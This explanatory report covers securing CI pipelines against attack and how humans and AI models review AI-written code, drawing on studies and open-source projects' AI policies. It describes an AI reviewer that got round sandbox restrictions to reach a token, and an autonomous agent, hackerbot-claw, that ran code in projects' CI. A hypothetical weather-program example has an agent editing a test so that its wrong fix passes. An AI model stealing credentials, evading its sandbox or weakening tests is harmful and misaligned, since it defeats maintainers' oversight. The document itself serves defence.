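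In one experiment by Isbarov and colleagues, restrictions on the AI reviewer's environment blocked three simple attempts to steal a token. A later attempt succeeded because GitHub's standard step for fetching code had left the token in a file the reviewer could open.

The safest place for the release password is outside the testing workflow. A project can test pull requests in one workflow and publish from another that only maintainers can start. The two must not share anything an outsider can alter, but for years many shared a cache, which stores downloaded and built files to speed up later runs. In December 2024, attackers poisoned the cache of Ultralytics, a Python package, and malicious releases reached its users. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a remedy in place since June, which lets runs that outsiders can start read the main code's cache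 but not write to it.

Maintainers can also publish packages without storing a password. In trusted publishing, the package registry accepts uploads from one named workflow and gives it a short-lived credential each time. With staged publishing on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, each new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. An attacker would have to take over the workflow and pass that step.

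Trusted publishing alone doesn't help if an attacker can start the release workflow. In April 2026, a workflow in the elementary-data project inserted comment text into a command. Fiedler and Larson recount how one crafted comment ran code with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and a release tag, and the project's own release system published the result. A read-only token would have stopped the attack before the attacker could change the repository.

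### Rules on what may be merged

Other controls apply after the checks have run. A protected branch accepts changes only through pull requests that meet conditions the maintainers have set, such as passing certain checks or getting an approval. GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) announced one such condition, which blocks a merge until a scan of the latest commit has finished and developers have dealt with every password it found in the new commits. People with bypass permission can merge anyway, and an agent working under such a person's account may have that permission too.

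Workflow files should have a required owner, a person who must approve any change to them, because a pull request can edit these files to alter its own checks. *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action* (Houwing, 2026) recommends reviewing workflows and preventing changes to releases after publication.

A project can also require approval from a second person. This would change common practice a good deal, since Cynthia and colleagues found that the developers they studied usually merged their own agents' work. A project with only one active maintainer cannot meet this requirement.

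GitHub doesn't let an account approve a pull request it opened, but one developer may control several agents with separate accounts and use one to approve another's work. To ensure independent review, a ban on self-approval has to treat those agents and the developer who directs them as one party.

### Protecting the weather program's tests

If an older test in the weather program checks that an empty column produces an error message, an agent's fix that returns 0 will fail it. The agent could then edit the test so that it passes. Adding more tests for the message wouldn't prevent this as long as the agent can edit all of them.

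An owners file can close it. This one names a maintainer, Amina, as owner of two folders:

```
/tests/      @amina
/.github/    @amina
```

The maintainers also set the main branch to require an owner's approval. The agent's pull request still passes its checks, but GitHub won't merge it until Amina approves. She sees that one line of an old test has changed from an error message to 0, and can ask whether anyone wanted that change. The second line covers the workflow files and the owners file itself, which the maintainers keep in the same folder, so the agent can't simply remove her name. The project should also cancel her approval when new commits arrive, because otherwise the agent could edit the test after she approves.

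Amina may still approve the edit without thinking about it. The rule also doesn't cover code written to fit the tests, such as the special case for "4,5", because that code is outside the protected folders. Settings elsewhere in the repository that control what the test tool skips need an owner too.

Requiring Amina's approval for test changes could take up much of her time. Agents' pull requests often change test code, and an owners file assigns reviewers by file location, so a harmless new test needs her approval just as a weakened existing test does. A project could save her some of this work by running its own copies of the existing tests and requesting her approval only when one fails.

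### How many projects restrict permissions

In scans of public workflows, most don't mention permissions. In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), 71.2% of about 380 workflows had no permissions setting. The study counts this as a security fault on the ground that GitHub then gives the token full write access. That is out of date for newer projects, because GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organizations but left existing ones unchanged. If a workflow lacks the setting, readers therefore can't tell from the file alone whether its token is read-only or has full write access.

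GitHub has acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still have full write access they don't need, though it gave no figure. Koishybayev and colleagues (2022) examined permission misuse and exposed secrets in 2.7 million workflow files, but their study predates the read-only default, so its results probably describe older projects better than new ones.

Excessive permissions can be easy to fix when the only fault is a missing setting. A change to Hugging Face's Transformers library, shown on SemanticDiff, gave read-only access to every workflow that had no permissions setting, and a scanner's warnings about excessive permissions fell from 116 to none. The developer expected no change in behaviour because the jobs that needed more access already had it set explicitly. The change may have removed fewer than 116 ways into the project, since a warning doesn't always indicate an exploitable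 weakness.

No study here compares the number of break-ins at projects with tight and loose permissions, but the hackerbot-claw campaign allows a rough comparison. The same attacker ran code in the CI of both Datadog and Trivy. Restrictions kept the damage small at Datadog, while at Trivy the attacker could access a long-lived token and the project lost control of its repository. Two cases can't establish how much tight permissions help on average, but the difference is what we would expect if least privilege limits damage.

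### GitHub's changes to its defaults

Many maintainers never change these settings, so GitHub's defaults probably matter more than its advice. On 8 December 2025, GitHub closed an easily overlooked gap in `pull_request_target`, which used to take its workflow file from the branch that a pull request targeted. Suppose the weather project had repaired a dangerous workflow in its default branch but kept an old branch for version 1.0. An attacker could have opened a pull request against the old branch and run the unrepaired workflow. GitHub now always takes the file from the default branch, so maintainers need to repair it only there, as GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains. The change doesn't help if the workflow in the default branch is itself dangerous.

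The June 2026 change to the standard fetching step doesn't cover workflows started by comments. GitHub also left an opt-out, with "unsafe" in its name so that reviewers notice it. Projects that had locked the step to one exact version, a common precaution against tampering, didn't get the new behaviour automatically.

That month GitHub also began previewing rules on who and what may start a workflow. Until then, anyone with write access could start one. Maintainers can now let a contributor or an agent such as Copilot write code without letting them run CI, according to GitHub (2026).

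The broadest change is the default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories, which GitHub postponed from 2 November to 2 December 2026. In November, GitHub ran two trial blocks of two hours each so that maintainers could see what would break. Maintainers can exempt individual workflows. Even well-staffed organizations needed time to prepare. The Python Software Foundation has two security specialists, funded by Alpha-Omega, and on 18 November one of them was still converting the last few repositories for the Python language's own projects.

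According to InfoQ, the automatic protections are moderate, while the two it considers strongest, trusted publishing and staged publishing, are still optional and unevenly adopted.

### What the restrictions cost

Reviewing held runs takes time, and TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* notes that this work falls largely on open-source maintainers and the people who manage CI for organizations. Approval also slows contributors down. A newcomer who might have learned of a misspelt name in two minutes now has to wait until a maintainer is available to approve the run. GitHub deletes runs left waiting for more than 30 days, according to its *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

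Some tests need a secret, for instance to log in to an outside service. Withholding secrets from a stranger's pull request makes the check safer to run but weaker as evidence, because these tests can't run as usual. The project can skip them, replace the service with an imitation, or run them after a maintainer has read the code. If it skips them, the green tick covers fewer tests than it would on a maintainer's own change.

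Approval can also become a habit. If one pull request in 1,000 is hostile, a maintainer who approves ten runs a day will see a hostile one only about every 100 days. Adnanthekhan predicts that some developers will tire of approving Copilot's runs and write a program to do it, perhaps with a cursory check by a language model. This would remove the human review that the rule depends on.

### Good permissions and bad code

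Restricting permissions does not show that code is correct, clear or wanted. The volunteer's weather fix needs no secrets or write access, so it could pass through a read-only, isolated CI run and still report a January average of 0 degrees. An owner or second approver might catch the mistake, but only by reviewing the code.

CI permissions also do not restrict harmful code after a merge. Once the weather program is on a user's computer, it runs with that user's access to files and the internet. In the XZ backdoor case, requiring releases to be built from the public repository would have made Jia Tan's build script visible to others, but it would not have ensured that anyone read it.

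## Experiments and surveys on reviewing AI-written code

If the tests miss a fault, a reviewer, either a person or another AI model, may still catch it before the change reaches users. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about 60% of the AI patches that had passed their tests, so reviewers do object to things that tests don't catch. That figure doesn't show how many faults the maintainers missed. To measure that, researchers have to give reviewers code with known faults.

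### Experiments with human reviewers

On GitHub, a participant in a code review can propose a revision to a few lines, and others can accept it with one click. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 people to review a set of changes that included one such revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI.

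Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the code as AI-written had no statistically supported effect. A small effect could have gone undetected, but the result suggests that a label alone won't make reviewers catch more mistakes in AI-written code. Agents' pull requests tend to be larger than people's, and if they are also harder to follow, reviewers may let more of their mistakes through.

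Two smaller experiments did find that students treated code differently when told a machine had written it. In one, described by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labeled as machine-written. In the other, 28 students repaired code from a language model, and those who knew its source put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

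In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) used false labels to test whether a patch's supposed author affects reviewers' choices. They showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, each with two patches that compiled and passed the relevant tests. Participants picked the better patch. Language models had written both, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the patch labelled as human, and a few admitted that the label was the reason.

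This does not necessarily conflict with Singh and colleagues' result. Telling people who wrote two similar patches and then inviting them to reconsider draws their attention to the label, which they can then use as a tie-breaker. Neither experiment suggests that people review AI-written code much more accurately once they know an AI wrote it.

### The hypocrite commits study

In August 2020, Wu and Lu, two security researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested reviewers who, unlike the participants in the experiments above, had not agreed to take part. Using false names, they sent a few small patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each patch fixed a minor fault but was also meant to introduce a vulnerability. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". They said they pointed out the flaw whenever a maintainer approved a patch by email,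 so that no flawed code would enter the kernel.

Their 2021 paper presented the patches as evidence that an attacker could get such flaws past review. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and disagreed, concluding that kernel developers had caught or ignored every patch that was actually invalid. Either way, a handful of patches is too few to estimate a detection rate.

The study is now better known for the controversy over its ethics. The researchers had not asked the maintainers for consent and had taken up volunteers' time. In April 2021, another member of the same research group submitted more faulty patches to the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, responded by banning contributions from the university. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of its earlier commits and found that most were fine. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew the paper.

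The reaction probably discouraged similar experiments, so there is little evidence of how often reviewers in live projects notice sabotage. A project could still run such a test on itself if its leaders agreed in advance and someone made sure that no planted flaw could be merged.

### What 239 practitioners said about passing checks

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78.2% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They published the answers in two papers in October 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Because both papers use the same survey, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

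In the second paper, Rahman and colleagues report how willing respondents were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed CI. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for a person's change and for an AI's. The last two columns compare each respondent's two ratings on the full five-point scale.

| Type of change | Would accept a person's | Would accept an AI's | Rated the AI's lower | Rated the AI's higher |
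|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% | 13.8% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% | 16.3% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% | 8.8% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% | 9.6% |
| Code that runs tasks in parallel | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% | 6.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 7.5% |
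| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% | 4.6% |

The largest gap is for refactoring, which should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Tests can confirm this only for the behaviour they cover, and respondents seem to rely on the author for the rest. The first two columns differ little for the riskiest changes because few respondents would accept either version without an explanation.

These gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second, which encourages respondents to contrast it with the first, and it asked specifically about additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds on that effect.

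Respondents also chose what most often convinces them they have checked a change enough to approve it. For a person's change, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves. For an AI's change, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. If they could not verify part of a change in the time available, 19.4% would block a person's change and 43.9% would block an AI's. The share who would approve the change and record the doubt was 19.8% for a person's change and 5.5% for an AI's.

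Respondents still found tests useful. Two-thirds (66.5%) wanted CI or tests to pass before they began reviewing an AI-written pull request. When checking difficult logic, 65.0% ran or read the tests for an AI's change, compared with 52.1% for a person's. But only 15.0% said they would trust such logic from an AI because its tests passed. One respondent used to skim new tests but now reads them especially closely, saying that AI-written tests often miss important cases even when coverage looks perfect.

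Half of the respondents (50.2%) gave the same answer for AI-written and human-written pull requests when asked what convinces them to approve. About a third initially trusted AI-written pull requests at least as much as human-written ones.

### Stated caution and observed behaviour

Reviewers' comments on GitHub offer some support for what they say in surveys. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. They may have examined the AI-written code more closely, or they may have had to repeat themselves because agents misunderstood their comments.

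The comparison also leaves out changes that nobody commented on, which are common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of the agentic pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. Developers often merge their own agents' work and may not think of themselves as its reviewers.

Reviewers may also become less strict with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agentic pull requests in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming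 more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers who have seen many good changes begin to approve by reflex. But the study doesn't measure code quality, so it can't rule out that agents improved during 2025, in which case their work would get more approvals and need fewer comments even from equally careful reviewers. The researchers tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time and found that experience mattered more, but the two are hard to tell apart because each reviewer's experience grows over time.

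*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite trend. It found that the share of merged agentic pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%, in early 2026. Both trends can be real, because a project can review more of its agents' work while each reviewer comments less.

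The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agentic pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better for judging whether review would catch a misunderstanding, because a developer who has just asked for a change tends to share the agent's idea of what it should do.

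### How accurate AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer reads the task and the proposed change, may run the code, and returns comments or a verdict. Shen and colleagues measured how accurately three Claude models reviewed 90 Django patches, all of which had passed their benchmark tests. After rechecking the labels, the researchers counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, but could not access the internet or see the human fix.

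| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.044 | 22 seconds |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 of 55 (47%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.095 | 39 seconds |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.120 | 49 seconds |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | $0.047 | 30 seconds |
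| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | $0.008 | 59 seconds |

The best setting still accepted 45% of the wrong patches. That figure overstates how often the reviewers failed, because many of the "wrong" patches failed a test for behaviour that the bug report may not have required. The reviewers did best on the few patches that clearly broke a stated requirement. When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the fault that the stronger test had found. Most of their false alarms were about behaviour that the human fix also has.

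In several low-effort reviews, the model gave its verdict without reasoning first, and it always passed the patch. Opus also seemed to rely on its memory of the human fix in 107 of its 270 reviews. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the others. The familiar bugs may have been harder, but remembering the published fix evidently did not make the model reliable at judging a different fix.

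Shen and colleagues work on a tool that puts every change through an AI review, so they had a commercial reason to find that such reviews work well. They still concluded that no setting is a strong gate.

Zhong and colleagues found that developers in real projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Over 95% of the AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, whereas people also asked what a change was for, discussed testing and explained how the project worked. The AI suggestions that developers adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human ones did. The low adoption rate suggests that developers don't find much of what AI reviewers write worth acting on, though it doesn't measure accuracy, since developers may ignore good advice.

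Pull requests with only automated comments are also less likely to be merged. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined agentic pull requests that had comments but no formal approval or rejection. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from review bots and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people.

The researchers attribute part of the gap to noisy comments. They looked at 98 unmerged pull requests that had only bot comments. On most of these, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem. But they did not do the same count for merged pull requests, so this can't show that noise caused the rejections. A simpler explanation is that people comment on changes they are interested in merging and leave the others to the bots.

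### Whether AI reviewers share the author's mistakes

Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations that began with an AI agent's comment on AI-written code. In 94% of them, the same product had written the code and reviewed it, so the writer and reviewer may well make the same mistakes.

Repeating a review with the same model doesn't add much either. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, and it gave the same verdict every time. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. Still, a project that takes a majority vote from three runs of the same reviewer would mostly be paying for the same verdict three times.

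Reviewing code with a different company's model should help catch mistakes that come from one model's training. It helps less when the code lacks the information needed to spot the mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three small experiments with planted bugs. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. On bugs that only someone who knew the subject would recognize, detection ranged from 0% to 100%.

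One function in these experiments estimated a rate between two known values but used the wrong interpolation method. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the input was sorted but declared the calculation correct. Detection varied just as widely in a panel of four models from three families, none of which had a specification. The experiments covered only five functions, so they can't give a general detection rate. But the problem is easy to see in the weather program, where no model can tell from the code alone that the maintainers want a blank cell instead of 0.

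These experiments used bugs planted by researchers, and the patches in Shen and colleagues' study came from many agents. Neither design shows whether a model is especially likely to miss mistakes made by its own model family. To test this, researchers would need models from several families to write patches, and each family to review all of them. Until then, a review by the model that wrote the code is better treated as a partial check than as an independent review.

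An AI review can also make the human review that follows less independent. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review. Those who had one concentrated on the code it flagged. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The experiment used old models, but better models could make people even more inclined to check only the code the AI flags. A project can avoid this by having the person review the change before seeing the AI's comments.

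### Review compared with testing

Tests check only what developers have written into them, but fatigue and familiarity with a contributor don't affect them as they can affect human reviewers. People can notice that a change solves the wrong problem, duplicates existing code or will be hard to maintain. AI reviewers can find faults that no existing test covers, but they are less consistent than tests and have less information about the project's goals than its maintainers do.

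Running an existing test suite takes only computing time, and an AI review in Shen and colleagues' experiment cost between 0.2 and 12 cents, excluding the machine it ran on. Human review capacity is much harder to increase. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common.

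In the invented project from the discussion of Bayes' rule, 570 of the 1,000 submissions are good changes that pass the tests, and 80 are bad changes that pass. If a maintainer needs 15 minutes for each, reading all 650 takes about 160 hours. Having Opus 5.5 review them at medium effort would cost about $60. If it did as well as it did on the Django patches, it would accept 537 good changes and 38 bad ones, so 93% of the changes it accepted would be good, compared with 88% of those that passed the tests. It would flag the other 75, of which 42 would be bad.

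A maintainer who reads only the flagged changes needs about 19 hours instead of 160, but never sees the 38 bad changes that the AI accepted. This may be a reasonable trade for documentation or an internal tool, but it is a poor one for login code, where a single missed fault can do serious damage and an attacker can tailor a change to get past the AI. The maintainer should read every change to login code, then use the AI's comments to look for anything missed.

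Tests also remain in the project, an advantage that a cost per change leaves out. A reviewer who spots the false January average in the weather program protects users from that one mistake. If the reviewer also has the volunteer change the test to expect a blank cell, CI will reject the same mistake in every later pull request, unless somebody changes the test back.

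## Studies of projects' written rules on AI contributions

Passing automated tests doesn't show whether maintainers want AI-written code at all. A growing number of projects state this in writing, usually in their guide for contributors or in a separate policy file. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) found 92 separate policy files among the 10,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Maintainers had created 84 of these in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92, so any quotation from a policy needs a date.

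### How many projects allow AI

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (May 2026), Hora and Robbes examined the 1,000 most-starred active repositories and found AI policies in 118. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI help, 51% required contributors to disclose it and 74% required human involvement, such as reviewing the AI's output. Hora and colleagues later collected 281 policies by searching 2,000 repositories and adding 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9% forbade it. Disclosure was required in 48.8%, and 67.3% expected the contributor to do substantial work, such as testing the code or explaining it to reviewers.

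In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) read the rules that 67 prominent projects had in February 2026. They classed 14 projects as prohibiting AI, 40 as accepting it under special conditions, and 13 as applying their ordinary quality standards to everyone. The analyst firm RedMonk's directory of about 86 organisations, *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), lists 72 formal policies, most of which permit AI under widely varying conditions.

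Some of the differences come from how the samples were chosen. Only 12% of the 2,000 popular repositories had a policy, compared with more than 80% of the organisations in the directory, which grew partly through tips from readers who knew of a policy. Robles and German (2026) show the same effect in *You can contribute if you*. They combined the 118 policies from the first study with a volunteer's list of 106 projects known for their AI rules. By their classification, 69% of the first group allowed AI, while 36% of the second banned it. None of these samples can show what share of all open-source projects ban AI.

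The results also depend on how each study categorizes policies. The 69% and the 78% describe the same 118 policies, but Robles and German had a separate category for policies that regulate AI. Hora and Robbes describe the terminal program Ghostty as allowing AI with disclosure and human involvement, whereas Robles and German quote Ghostty when explaining why projects ban AI. Many policies are hard to categorize because they allow some AI contributions and ban others. Of the 40 projects that Yang and colleagues classed as accepting AI under conditions, 43% also refused some kinds of AI contribution outright.

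Hora and colleagues take the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming stricter. The comparison is weak because the first study counted policies that discourage AI, while the second counted only those that forbid it. The first study's count included the policy of the social network Mastodon, which said it generally does not encourage AI-assisted contributions. The second study also searched instruction files for coding agents, which a project hostile to agents is less likely to have.

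### Bans

As of August 2026, the Zig programming language project banned LLM-generated content, "whether it be code or prose". Its maintainers see reviewing a newcomer's first pull request as an investment in someone who may become a trusted contributor. If a model wrote the code, their comments do little to teach the newcomer, so they lose that investment even when the code is good.

In February 2026, QEMU, a program that imitates one computer's hardware on another, declined any contribution that its maintainers believed to contain AI output, because copyright and licensing law for such output was unsettled. Like many projects, QEMU relies on the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. Its maintainers doubt that anyone can truthfully certify this for code of unknown origin. The operating system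 NetBSD presumed AI-written code to be tainted but let its core team approve exceptions in writing.

Robles and German found 42 bans and sorted them by main reason. Eighteen projects cited code quality, 16 cited copyright, and eight objected on ethical grounds, such as the treatment of the workers who label training data. The first group might drop their bans if models improve, and the second might do so if the law becomes clearer, but neither change would resolve the ethical objections. Bans were once concentrated in low-level system software, according to RedMonk, but have since spread to desktop programs and games.

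### Disclosure

Disclosing AI use lets reviewers decide how closely to look at a contribution. It also leaves a record in case a model turns out to have copied licensed code. As of August 2026, the Deno project, which makes software for running JavaScript, required contributors to mention any AI tools in the pull request's description. It said it would not penalize contributors for using AI, but would reject pull requests suspected of hiding it.

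Projects disagree about how contributors should disclose AI use. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* describes the June 2026 rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. One sentence in the pull request description was enough disclosure, but contributors could not credit AI in a commit with a label such as "assisted-by", because the maintainers wanted it to be clear that a person was accountable. RustPython required that label, with the name of the agent and model. A developer who used the same agent settings for both projects would break one project's rules.

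Many policies require disclosure only when AI use is "significant" or "substantial", but few define these words. The Godot game engine's policy does define them, and it presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial. The Linux kernel project dropped its requirement to name the model to avoid giving software companies free advertising.

### A person who can explain the change

According to Rahman and colleagues, the compiler toolkit LLVM allowed AI help as of October 2026 but made contributors responsible for understanding, checking, disclosing and maintaining the result. Kubernetes likewise expects contributors to know why their code works, as well as that it works. It closes a pull request if the contributor can't personally explain what the AI changed, and it doesn't let contributors have an AI reply to reviewers for them.

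In the weather project, a reviewer could ask the volunteer why the average of no readings should be 0, and she might notice her mistake while trying to answer. Somebody who had just forwarded an agent's patch might have no answer, although they could ask the agent to write one. The rule therefore works best when reviewers ask about things a contributor would know only from using the program.

Hora and colleagues found only three policies that waived this requirement and permitted full automation, while 26 refused contributions from unsupervised agents.

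### The same standard with or without AI

Some projects judge a change without asking what tools produced it. In February 2026, curl, a program for transferring data, applied its licensing and quality rules "independent if AI is used or not". ClickHouse, a database, did not require contributors to disclose AI use and compared AI to a keyboard in its policy. Projects that take this approach don't have to define or detect AI use.

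The curl project did not accept code just because it passed CI. Contributors still had to ensure that they had the right to submit the code, and maintainers had to want the change. The project did have AI-specific rules for security reports. It told people not to paste in AI-generated reports, and it immediately banned anyone who submitted a made-up one.

### Why projects ask for more than passing tests

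Robles and German recorded the reasons given by the 42 projects that banned AI and by 34 that regulated it. They found no reasons in the policies that simply allowed it.

| Reason | Projects that ban AI (42) | Projects that regulate AI (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' workload | 34 | 30 |
| Code quality | 33 | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Trust and conversation between people | 15 | 14 |
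| Newcomers' learning | 14 | 12 |

All 34 of the regulating projects also wanted contributors to understand their changes. Copyright is the reason that most clearly separates the two groups, probably because a careful contributor can fix poor code but can't find out where a model's output came from. Tests don't reveal the source either, since copied code passes them as easily as original code.

Tests address code quality, but maintainers have seen AI contributions that included tests and still did not work. The security-testing project Metasploit received some that "looked really neat, and did nothing" they claimed to do. Apache Flink, which processes streams of data, warned that it would close AI-generated pull requests whose tests do not exercise the change. Its maintainers had evidently encountered the problem that the coverage studies measured.

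A change can also work and still waste reviewers' time. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, reported receiving 1,000-line AI-written pull requests for features that nobody had requested. Tests may show that such a feature works, but maintainers still have to decide whether they want it and are willing to look after it for years.

LLVM's rule about newcomers has the least to do with testing. It forbids using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", because these are seldom urgent and exist to help people learn the code. An AI-generated fix that is correct and passes every test would still break the rule, because it would take a learning opportunity away from a newcomer.

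Projects give some weight to whether a contribution can be tested. NumPy, SciPy and several others allow disclosed AI code but not AI-written bug reports. If a report describes a bug that doesn't exist, someone has to spend time trying to reproduce it to find out. Of the 209 projects in Robles and German, only DuckDB, a database, explicitly distinguished bug fixes, which have a verifiable right answer, from new features, which require design judgement. In the larger policy count, 27.8% of policies forbid AI in discussions and only 14.9% forbid it in code, which fits this pattern.

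### Hidden use and the cost of honesty

Most of these rules depend on contributors telling the truth. In *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, lechynte collects arguments about the policy of GCC, a widely used set of compilers. One commenter, quotemstr, objects that unenforceable rules that punish honesty make people dishonest. Another, dskoll, replies that liars would have to keep their lies consistent for years while answering questions about code they didn't write.

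The maintainer alx.manpages, who has enforced such a rule, finds AI use easy to recognize in substantial changes from people who aren't regular contributors. The giveaway is a basic mistake two lines away from a place where the same thing is done perfectly. But a maintainer can't know how many AI-written changes went unnoticed, and these mistakes may become rarer as models improve.

Recorded disclosure of AI use is low. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight well-known scientific Python projects, all of which ask for disclosure. In the median project, 4.56% of 2026 pull requests carried a disclosure. Agents start a far larger share of pull requests across GitHub, but that figure covers very different projects, so the difference is not an estimate of how many people hide their AI use.

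If disclosing AI use brings extra scrutiny, it puts honest contributors at a disadvantage to dishonest ones. Many reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they would be less willing to accept an AI's change. However, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment that detected no penalty for a disclosure in the commit message, although reviewers rated identical code lower when they believed a junior developer had written it. The reviewers came from a population where AI use was normal, and the message presented AI as a tool rather than the author. The result could well differ in a project whose maintainers distrust AI.

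Some rules fall mainly on newcomers. Five of the projects in Robles and German, including the data library Polars, let maintainers exempt trusted contributors from their AI restrictions. A ban on AI-written comments is harder on people who are not confident in English, which may be why Directus, a content-management system, allows AI to draft and translate messages. Having no rules can also hurt honest contributors. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) points out that low-effort AI submissions delay every careful contributor in the same queue.

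### Attackers and unsupervised agents

A policy can't stop somebody who intends to break it. Jia Tan, who planted the XZ backdoor, would presumably have agreed to any rule about accountability. Many policies would have excluded hackerbot-claw, which called itself an autonomous agent, but its code ran at Datadog before any maintainer could have enforced such a policy.

Some projects address the agents directly. As of August 2026, the contributor guide for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models, told unsupervised agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Yang and colleagues note that such instructions work only if the agent reads and follows them. An attacker can tell an agent to ignore them, so they are useful mainly against careless operators.

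Written rules help maintainers avoid some arguments. Before Kubernetes had a policy, many pull requests turned into debates about AI use. Maintainers can now point to the policy or use it to justify closing a pull request. Other projects similarly use their rules to support submission limits or requirements that an existing contributor vouch for a newcomer.

### Evidence that policies change anything

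The main evidence comes from a study of 385 AI policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich. According to Hora and colleagues, the study found that adopting a policy was associated with more disclosure, more engagement by maintainers and richer discussion during review. Rahman and colleagues report that it also found differences in code quality.

These are associations, and other explanations are plausible. A project may write a policy because it has begun to receive more AI contributions, which would lead to more disclosures and discussion even without a policy. More disclosure may also mean only that people have started to report AI use that was already happening.

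All eight scientific Python projects asked for disclosure, but only three of 11 quantum-computing projects did. The median quantum-computing project had disclosures on 0.43% of its pull requests, about a tenth of the rate in the scientific Python projects. However, the groups are small and differ in other ways, and one person can dominate a project's figures. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

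Hora and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether people follow the policies and whether measures such as closing pull requests and banning users reduce poor contributions without discouraging good ones. Researchers could start by comparing how often merged changes needed repair before and after a project adopted its policy. They would also need to look at similar projects without a policy, because agents improved over the same period, so repair rates might have fallen anyway.

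## How maintainers changed their intake of contributions

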